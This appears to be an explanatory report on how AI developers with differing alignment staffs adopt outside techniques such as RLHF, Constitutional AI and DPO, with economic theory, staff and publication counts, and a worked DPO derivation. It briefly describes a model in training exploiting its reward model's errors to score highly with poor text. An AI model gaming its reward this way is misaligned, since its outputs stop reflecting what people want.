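# How AI developers with large and small research staffs adopt published alignment techniques

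## Absorptive capacity and how language models are aligned

After its first round of training, a language model predicts text and does little else reliably. Developers then use methods called alignment techniques to train it to follow instructions, give useful answers and refuse harmful requests. Many developers rely on techniques that others invented. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, came from a university in 2023. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, came from the company Anthropic in 2022. Other companies, nonprofits and hobbyists have since adopted both.

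AI developers differ greatly in how many alignment researchers they employ. Those with more may adopt outside techniques sooner or use them better, but nobody has published a test of this across the industry. The evidence consists of documented cases and a few counts of staff and papers. Economists have studied the same question in older industries for decades, and they call a firm's ability to adopt and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity.

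### A firm's own research as a way of learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that a firm's own research and development (R&D) often builds it as a by-product. Economists had usually reasoned that leaks of knowledge discourage research, because the firm that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with its competitors. In *Innovation and Learning*, which set out the formal version of their argument a year earlier, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) added that leaks also give firms a reason to do research, because a firm needs research of its own to use what leaks from others.

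Their model of where a firm's technical knowledge comes from fits on one line:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

- z is the amount the firm adds to its technical knowledge.
- M is the firm's own research.
- R is the research of its rivals, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that research which leaks out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
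- γ, also between 0 and 1, is absorptive capacity: the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm can actually use.

A technique from a university belongs in T, and a rival lab's published technique belongs in θR. The firm gets only the fraction γ of either. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) restates the part of the model that concerns rivals and explains that γ rises with the firm's own research and falls as the outside knowledge gets harder to learn. The 1989 model also assumes that an extra unit of own research raises γ by more when the knowledge is harder to learn, which is the assumption that matters for alignment staff.

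The general model does not specify the exact shape of γ, so a worked example has to borrow a formula, and Grünfeld's *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (2001) has a simple one. For a firm that can learn nothing without doing research, it reduces to γ = aM/(1 + aM), where a higher value of a means that each unit of the firm's own research helps it learn more. Leahy and Neary report a formula of the same shape from the economist Martin, in which a falls steadily as difficulty rises, so it is reasonable to read a as the ease of the method.

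Take a small firm with M = 1 and a large firm with M = 9. Other developers have done 12 units of research, half of which leaks out (θ = 0.5), and universities supply T = 4. Both firms therefore face the same 10 units of outside knowledge. (What the two might learn from each other is left aside.)

| Outside method | Small firm absorbs | Large firm absorbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (a = 9) | 9.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
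| Hard (a = 1/3) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Nearly impossible (a = 1/99) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With the easy method, the large firm does nine times as much research as the small one but absorbs hardly any more from outside. Its total is still higher (z = 18.9 against 10), but nearly all of the difference comes from its own research. With the hard method, the large firm absorbs three times as much as the small one.

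The bottom row complicates the theory. Leahy and Neary object to the 1989 assumption that a firm's own research keeps mattering more as difficulty rises, because at the extreme nobody can absorb anything and research staff don't help. The theory is therefore best read as a claim about methods of moderate to high difficulty. If no outside developer manages to copy a technique, we learn little about the value of research staff.

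According to the 1990 paper, knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, when it builds on a long chain of earlier findings, when its field moves fast, when nobody has written it down explicitly, or when its producers did not have the firm's particular needs in mind. Alignment techniques differ in these ways. A paper that comes with a short formula and working code is explicit and close to ready for use, unlike one that outlines a training run but leaves out the data and the many small choices that made it work.

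Cohen and Levinthal tested their model of absorptive capacity on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which R&D managers rated the relevance of eleven scientific fields on a seven-point scale. They expected firms to spend more on research where progress depended on basic science, which is less tailored to a firm's needs and so harder to absorb. In one of their estimates, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales. For an applied science, spending was lower by about 0.08 percent of sales. Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because the field moved quickly, as AI research does today.

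This support is indirect because the regressions show that firms spent money as if research helped them learn, not that any firm adopted an outside method sooner. Even the link to spending is contested. Grünfeld modeled two competing firms and found that strong absorption effects can reduce research, since each firm holds back when its rival would learn more from its work. That result concerns how much research firms choose to do and does not dispute that a given amount of research helps them learn. Leahy and Neary also list later studies that support the basic idea, including work on industries in thirteen OECD countries and a case study of pharmaceuticals. *The network advantage* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report because it applies the concept to AI patents in China. It found that privately owned firms turned knowledge from other regions into local innovation more consistently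 than foreign-owned firms did, but patenting is very different from training a chatbot.

### Why a headcount is a rough measure

To apply the model to alignment, we have to decide what to count as M. Cohen and Levinthal held that absorptive capacity is specific to a field, so a firm's total research budget would be the wrong quantity. Alignment staff are a more specific measure, but counting only them could leave out people with relevant knowledge, because alignment techniques are also training techniques. An engineer who has spent years making models better at mathematics knows much of what it takes to run an alignment technique, and may never have worked on safety. We have to use the cases to determine which group's knowledge counts as "related".

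Cohen and Levinthal stressed that a firm's capacity depends on how well its employees communicate as well as on what they know. Someone who follows the outside literature is of limited use if the colleagues who build the product cannot understand the explanation. On this view, ten alignment researchers who sit with the training team could add more to a firm's capacity than fifty in a separate building. New hires do not raise capacity quickly, because they need time to learn how the firm works.

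A large staff can even make a lab less receptive to published techniques. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a group whose members share too much of the same specialised knowledge may stop taking in outside ideas, the "not-invented-here" syndrome. Inventing also takes time away from learning from others. Savin and Egbetokun (2013), in *Emergence of Innovation Networks from R&D Cooperation with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, keep the additive form of the 1989 model but make each firm divide its research budget between the two. A lab whose alignment researchers spend all their time on in-house methods may absorb less than its headcount suggests.

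Finally, a technique that is hard to use when it is published may be easy a year later. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when it comes built into equipment, because the buyer then needs less expertise. Similarly, once a free software library includes an alignment technique, a user can run it without being able to derive it.

### The training recipe of 2022

The techniques in the later cases mostly replaced or modified parts of one recipe, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a large model that could often do a task when a user showed it some examples, but which had learned to predict text, not to do what a user wanted. All the training after this text-prediction phase is called post-training. The InstructGPT recipe is now a historical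 baseline, but its vocabulary is still used.

Alignment begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model still learns to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and better collection of text. SFT is limited because someone has to write every example, and because imitation gives the model no direct information about which of two passable answers people would prefer.

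The developer collects comparisons by having the model produce several answers to the same prompt and a person judge which is better. Two answers compared this way are called a preference pair. OpenAI gathered its comparisons on prompts that customers had submitted through its API, which lets outside programmers use its models.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one, by minimising

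−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 50 percent. If the first is ahead by 2, the chance is about 88 percent. The developer now has an automatic judge that can score millions of new answers without further human work.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small so that one bad batch does not ruin the model. Human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning are together known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI credits the method to earlier work from 2017 and 2020.

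One more ingredient is needed. The reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and it is least reliable on answers unlike the ones it has seen. A language model under pressure to score well will drift towards exactly those answers, and can end up with text that scores highly and reads badly. The quantity that training maximises therefore includes a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

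Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalized. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes if β is too low and barely changes if β is too high.

Some of these stages are harder to copy than others. Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples and ordinary training code. The PPO stage usually involves four networks at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a network that estimates the expected score. The developer also has to generate new answers throughout training and tune several settings that affect each other. Much of the knowledge of how to do this well is practical and never published, and Cohen and Levinthal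 considered this kind of knowledge hard to absorb. Direct preference optimization later removed the need for both the reward model and reinforcement learning.

A developer may struggle to adopt a technique because it lacks users or money, rather than knowledge. OpenAI had prompts from real customers and could pay people to compare answers. Employing more alignment researchers doesn't make up for a lack of users or money, and a developer with plenty of both may need few such researchers.

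### Who adopts

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They have large general training staffs, and most also employ alignment researchers, so if one of them adopts an outside technique quickly, it is hard to tell which group made that possible. They also publish little about how they train their current models. A lab may use a technique for a long time without saying so, or may pass over it because the lab has a better one of its own.

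Smaller developers, such as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also train models from scratch, but with fewer people and less computing power. Some document their training in detail, which makes it far easier to tell when they made each choice than it is for the frontier labs.

Fine-tuners, who range from companies to single hobbyists, start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and train it further for their own purposes. Most have little or no alignment staff, but the original developer may already have post-trained the model they download. They can therefore benefit from an alignment technique without understanding it, as the buyer of a machine benefits from its engineering. They can also damage that earlier training without noticing.

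### What the theory predicts

If Cohen and Levinthal's model carries over to alignment, the number of alignment staff should matter little for techniques that are easy to copy. Fine-tuners and small developers should adopt these about as soon as the frontier labs do, and with similar results. For techniques that are hard to copy but not out of reach, developers with more alignment staff should have a shorter adoption lag (the time from a method's publication to the release of a model documented to use it) or should get more out of the method. Evidence for the model would be a gap between developers with more and fewer alignment staff that widens as techniques get harder to copy. Finding that well-staffed labs adopt everything sooner would not be enough, since such labs are also richer.

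There are two rival explanations. One is that general training staff absorb the techniques. PPO is hard because reinforcement learning on large models is hard, and people can learn to do it without any interest in safety. The other is commercial motive. People who compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's found InstructGPT's more appropriate and better at following the constraints in an instruction. A company might well adopt the method for those selling points alone. Commercial motive should be weaker for techniques that mainly teach a model to refuse, because they benefit the developer less directly.

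Cases where these explanations lead to different predictions are the most useful. If a developer with strong engineers and almost no alignment staff quickly adopted a hard technique and used it well, that would be evidence against the alignment-staff prediction and in favour of general training staff. If the same developer adopted the parts of a technique that make a model more useful and left out the parts that make it safer, commercial motive would become the better explanation. The strongest support for the alignment-staff prediction would come from two developers with similar engineers, money and customers but very different numbers of alignment researchers, if only the one with more alignment researchers made a hard safety technique work.

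## How alignment staff and adoption are measured

To test the alignment-staff prediction, we need to know how much alignment research each developer's staff do, and when and how well the developer adopted a given outside technique. Most companies keep the size of their safety teams private, so outsiders count publications or estimate headcounts, and they disagree about which work and which people to include. Adoption is even harder to measure because the frontier labs publish little about their training.

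### Counting publications

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute gave the panel evidence that included a count of each company's publications on technical AI safety up to 31 May 2026.

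| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 publications. The list is limited to publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities, research into what happens inside a model (interpretability), and work on supervising models at tasks that people cannot easily check. It excludes research aimed mainly at capability, papers on hallucinations, and model cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a new model. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for AI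 Lab Watch, a project that evaluates the companies' safety practices. The institute then updated it and added xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral from its own research.

These rules suit the institute's purpose better than ours. Many alignment techniques also make a model more useful, so a paper on a better way to train with preference pairs could be classed as capability research. Model cards are also one of the main places where a company documents the techniques it has adopted, so a company could adopt every published alignment technique, describe them all in its model cards, and still have a count of zero.

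An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper was included if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. Thirty-one of the papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, a category that in the survey includes both RLHF and Constitutional AI. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about making models reliable on unusual inputs, and 9 about safety evaluations. If absorptive capacity is specific to a field, the 31 feedback papers are the most relevant, because an interpretability researcher may be no better prepared than any other engineer to run someone else's preference training.

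Delaney and colleagues also explained why a count of papers can miss much of a company's safety research. Some of that work makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors. Publishing work on resisting attacks can help attackers, and sometimes nobody wants to write a paper. Counts can also contain errors. Delaney and colleagues had to correct the first version of their survey because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers.

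A looser definition gives a much larger corporate total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 of them corporate. The count includes policy research and topics such as bias and privacy, and a language model sorted the papers. The universities wrote about twice as many papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. OpenAI's citation count is probably too low, because the dataset seems to lack the InstructGPT paper, which alone had about 13,000 citations.

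Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with both corporate and university authors, but noted that academic experts constantly move to corporate labs and back. A lab may therefore learn a university's method by hiring someone who already knows it, and publication counts would not show this.

Changes in publication counts over time are also hard to interpret. The institute counted 13 safety publications from Google DeepMind in 2023 and 9 in 2025. Strauss and colleagues found that the company's published AI research of all kinds dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited reporting that it may be holding work back for competitive reasons. The lower safety count may therefore reflect a change in publication policy rather than a loss of researchers.

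Anthropic's trend in safety publishing depends on whether we look at the number of safety publications or their share of everything the company publishes. The number nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, found that the share fell over the years while OpenAI's rose. One explanation the author suggests is that Anthropic now writes more about its products. The analysis used a language model to classify 86 items from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 from Google DeepMind by title alone. The Anthropic and OpenAI items are blog posts, while the Google DeepMind items come from an index of papers. The author considers this mismatch the biggest weakness of the comparison.

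### Counting people

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies directly, asking for the name and purpose of each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, with an approximate number of full-time technical staff. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and "safety oversight & control". Anthropic named its teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities, and said there were more. Meta named two teams.

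Outsiders have made their own estimates. In a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate and wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her total appears in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, but this unsigned summary of the column is a weak source for a figure that depends so much on definitions.

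*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the number of safety staff at about 70 organisations. Each estimate is "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives a figure for OpenAI from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there. His figure covers staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work.

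| Source | Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman, August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on the safety of future AGI | About 16, down from about 30 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Olson, March 2026, as reported by Mentat | Full-time safety staff, with no published definition | About 373 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI together |
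| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Technical staff on teams focused on safety research | Z.ai 10 or more; no figure from the others |

The 2025 field count lists 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, less than a quarter of Olson's total for those three and xAI. Some of the gap is probably undercounting. One reader said that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noted that the author had always revised the figures upwards, which suggested that the true numbers were 50 to 100 percent higher. The author agreed that the figures might be too low and said that many other employees could be working on safety part of the time. But even doubling the 85 would give 170, less than half of Olson's total. Hiring between the two dates may explain some of the remaining gap, and different definitions of a safety job probably explain more.

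OpenAI is the clearest example of how staff counts depend on who is included. The field count has 15 people there and Kokotajlo had about 16, while Mentat mentions a figure of roughly 200 without making clear whether it is Olson's. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with future systems, and Goldman noted that others at the company worked on the safety of its current models. The narrow counts are too narrow for this report because they could leave out an employee who trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, and such an employee is a likely user of refusal techniques developed elsewhere. The broad counts may include too many people, since Mentat warns that "safety" can also cover policy work and content moderation.

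A company with no publications in the institute's count may still have safety staff. Z.ai has none, but at least ten technical employees in what it calls its Safety Center work on jailbreak prevention and filters for its current products. At xAI, by contrast, the institute separately found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and Mentat mentions reports of two or three people.

Olson's total comes to 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees, but that count covers everyone on the payroll, including salespeople. To separate the alignment-staff explanation from its rival, we would need the ratio of safety staff to general training staff, which nobody has published. Job advertisements are a possible substitute. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found in March that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic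 and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. They did not separate safety from other research, and they cautioned that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none.

The figures support a coarse grouping. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have much more alignment research than Meta, by both publications and people. By publications alone, Meta is somewhat ahead of Alibaba, and the remaining four companies have none. The order within the top three changes with the measure, so the figures don't firmly support any argument that depends on whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI has more alignment researchers. The four companies in the field count employ only about 90 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted, and most of the others work at universities, nonprofits, smaller companies and government institutes. Even if the company figures are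 twice as high, there is a lot of outside research for a lab to adopt.

### Four grades of adoption

A company that mentions a technique in a footnote has done far less with it than one that has rebuilt its training around it. It helps to distinguish four grades of adoption:

- Cited: the developer refers to the technique in a paper or model report.
- Used in a released model: the developer states that it trained a particular released model with the technique.
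- Modified with reasons given: the developer changed the technique and explained why.
- Tested for effect: the developer compared results with and without the technique, or with different versions of it, and published what it found.

If a company reports that it trained a chatbot with Constitutional AI but shortened the list of principles because the full list made the model refuse harmless requests, it has modified the technique and given a reason. If it also trained a second version on the full list and published both refusal rates, it has tested the effect of the change.

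Citation is the weakest evidence of adoption. It shows that someone at the company knew of the technique, which is the first part of absorptive capacity, but researchers cite plenty of work they never use. Use in a released model is stronger evidence, and it also provides the date needed to calculate the adoption lag. It is little evidence of skill, since a developer can run a free software library on its default settings and get a mediocre result.

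We learn more about how well a developer uses a technique from its modifications and tests. A developer's stated reasons for a change matter because an unexplained change could be an improvement, a shortcut or a mistake. A test has to measure what the technique is meant to achieve. If a company adopts a safety technique and reports only that its model got better at mathematics, we still don't know whether the model became safer. Developers also need not meet the grades in order, as a small developer may carefully test a technique that it has not changed.

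Testing a technique and rejecting it does not count as adoption, but it is evidence of absorptive capacity because it can take as much expertise as adopting the technique would. If a developer uses a method that closely resembles a published one without naming or citing it, the resemblance alone should not count as adoption. Training a model on written principles, for example, is a general enough idea that two labs could reach it independently.

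### What model reports leave out

All four grades depend on what developers choose to publish. The institute's panel gave the companies letter grades on information sharing: Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, Alibaba, xAI and Z.ai a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. The ten indicators behind these letter grades include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), whether it reports serious incidents, whether it has joined voluntary commitments, and how it engages with safety regulation. None covers which techniques the company used in post-training, so the letter grades don't measure how much we can learn about its training. The closest indicator is whether the company publishes a specification of how its models should behave, which it can do without revealing how it trains them to behave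 that way. DeepSeek tied for the lowest grade, yet the institute notes that it releases its models' weights and even checkpoints from partway through training.

Companies with better grades also leave things out. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that the model card's summary did not mention them. OpenAI accidentally graded some released models on their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) during training, though it had publicly urged developers not to train on this reasoning. Outsiders know about the lapse because OpenAI investigated it and published the result.

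The gap between what lab employees and outsiders know may be widest in alignment training. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimated how much more the employees of a frontier lab know than a well-connected outsider. They guessed that inside access is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which was similar to the median view of the lab employees they had asked. But they singled out alignment training and the prevention of misuse as the most important areas in which employees know much more. Their main example was character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Very little is public about how frontier companies do it, or about how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. A lab that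 trains its models on written principles might well do so during character training, so public evidence on the adoption of Constitutional AI is likely to be especially thin.

Secrecy also makes both the start and the end of the adoption lag hard to date. A technique can reach other labs before it is published. Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size against the amount of training text, when DeepMind published them. A lab may also use a technique long before it releases the resulting model. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release, and it kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Labs now tend to release models sooner after training, but a difference of two or three months between two developers' lags is still too small to mean much.

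If a model report does not mention a technique, we should record its use as unknown. We should record non-adoption only if the developer says it tried the technique and dropped it, or describes its training completely enough to rule the technique out. Treating an omission as non-adoption would bias the comparison against the frontier labs, which would look slower than small developers that document their training, even if all of them had started using a technique in the same month.

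## Direct preference optimization at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI

The reward model and the PPO stage were the hardest parts of the 2022 recipe to copy. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can drop both and train a language model directly on preference pairs, with a loss hardly more complicated than the one used to train a reward model. Within six months, small teams at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, and at the Allen Institute for AI had released chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

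Direct preference optimization (DPO) largely spread without much help from alignment staff, as one would expect of such a simple technique if the theory of absorptive capacity holds for alignment. But it took longer to spread than its simplicity suggests, and the people who made it work knew more than a typical fine-tuner.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF trains a model π to maximise the average of the penalised reward from the 2022 recipe:

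E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ]

E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that π generates. As before, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. PPO approaches the maximum step by step, but Rafailov and colleagues started from an exact formula for it that earlier researchers had derived.

To find it, divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and write r/β as log exp(r/β), so that both terms fit into one logarithm:

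minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the solution would be to make π equal to the denominator. But the denominator's values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), fixes this:

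Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), over all answers y

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Because Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum is where π equals π*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that chooses actions, and π* is the optimal policy.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the starting model gives each a 50 percent chance, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost never gives the worse answer, and with β = 10, it gives the better one only 52.5 percent of the time.

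A real model could write an astronomical number of answers, so nobody can compute Z(x) and use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

We can therefore read a reward off from how far the optimal policy has moved from the starting model, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Z(x) is still there, but preference data removes it. The usual assumption about such data is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

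P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT rested on the same σ. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. What remains contains only the optimal policy and the starting model. Putting the model in training in place of π*, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

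−log σ( β log(π(preferred|x) / π₀(preferred|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)) )

To compute the DPO loss, a developer needs four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the frozen starting model. The developer doesn't have to train a reward model or generate new answers during training. DPO needs two networks in memory, compared with about four for the PPO stage. A developer can also run the frozen model over the whole dataset beforehand and store its log-probabilities, so that only one model is in memory during training.

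### The loss for one preference pair

A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's words or word pieces, so values around −50 are ordinary for a short reply. In the invented numbers below, the first column is the starting model, and the other two are possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| | Start | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −50 | −45 | −55 |
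| Log-probability, rejected answer | −48 | −58 | −68 |
| Change, preferred answer | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Change, rejected answer | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Margin (difference between the changes) | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| β × margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Implied chance of preferring the right answer | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

At the start, the model in training and the frozen copy are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, for every pair. The starting model gave the rejected answer a slightly higher probability, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the frozen copy. In result A, the preferred answer has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO weights each pair by the implied chance of getting it wrong, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18 for this pair, so the pair now influences training less than those the model still ranks badly.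 When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

In result B the model has become less likely to write either answer, but the loss is the same because it depends only on the margin. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert, who worked on both of the models described below, shows a training run on a small model in which the margin widens while the preferred answer's probability can drift down. Some of the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, which nobody has judged.

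β determines how far the model has to move before a preference pair has little further effect on training. For an implied preference of 90 percent, β times the margin has to be about 2.2, which requires a margin of 22 with β = 0.1 but only 4.4 with β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move a long way to fit labels that may be mistaken. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

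### The gap between May and October 2023

The Stanford experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. It chose DPO's summary over the human one about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's about 57 percent. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary in 58 percent of cases. Rafailov and colleagues got these results with almost no tuning and left larger models to future work.

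*Direct Preference Optimization* was released on 29 May 2023, and the first DPO model to attract wide notice, Zephyr-β, came out in October. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook, that people needed the time to find the right data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates. He is recalling work he took part in, and his explanations about data and about settings are not equally convincing.

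The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, is by itself a weak explanation for the five-month delay. Zephyr's team used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, forty times lower than the rate for its own supervised fine-tuning and 600 times lower than the usual default of 3 × 10⁻⁴ given in *RLHF progress*, a post by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. A developer who carried over familiar settings would have been far off. But Rafailov and colleagues list a default of 10⁻⁶ in their appendix, only twice Zephyr's rate, though with a different optimizer and larger batches. A developer who copied the inventors' settings would have been close to the right value.

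The case for data is better. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, a project led from Tsinghua University, named data as the main obstacle that kept open developers from training on preferences. Large companies paid people to compare answers, while public datasets were mostly small or covered a single task. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open-weight models. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written criteria and a reason for each score. On 400 test pairs it agreed with individual human judges 59.7 percent of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with one another. (Ties counted, so guessing would have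 scored 33 percent.)

Anthropic had already released a large public set of human preferences, containing 170,000 dialogues, which Rafailov and colleagues had used. In a Stanford lecture, *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) showed provisional results from training the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's data and on UltraFeedback. Anthropic's data, which researchers accept is noisy, gave a small improvement in chat, safety and truthfulness. UltraFeedback gave bigger gains. Since the model and the algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the data.

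The UltraFeedback paper appeared in October 2023, the same month as Zephyr. Adoption took about five months from DPO's publication, but only weeks once suitable data was public. Mistral, a French company, released a better starting model at almost the same time. DPO had been easy to copy all along, but small developers had lacked training data. More alignment researchers would not obviously have helped them adopt it sooner, unless those researchers had built the dataset.

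### Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, were fourteen authors who signed as Hugging Face's H4 team, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". They started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a public collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. A first attempt on the whole collection produced a model that got capital letters wrong and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.
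2. They turned UltraFeedback's scores into preference pairs. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. The worst answer would have been the obvious choice, but the team wanted variety and a harder task.
3. They ran DPO on these pairs for three epochs (full passes through the data), with β = 0.1.

A typical experiment took two to four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The team paid nobody to compare answers.

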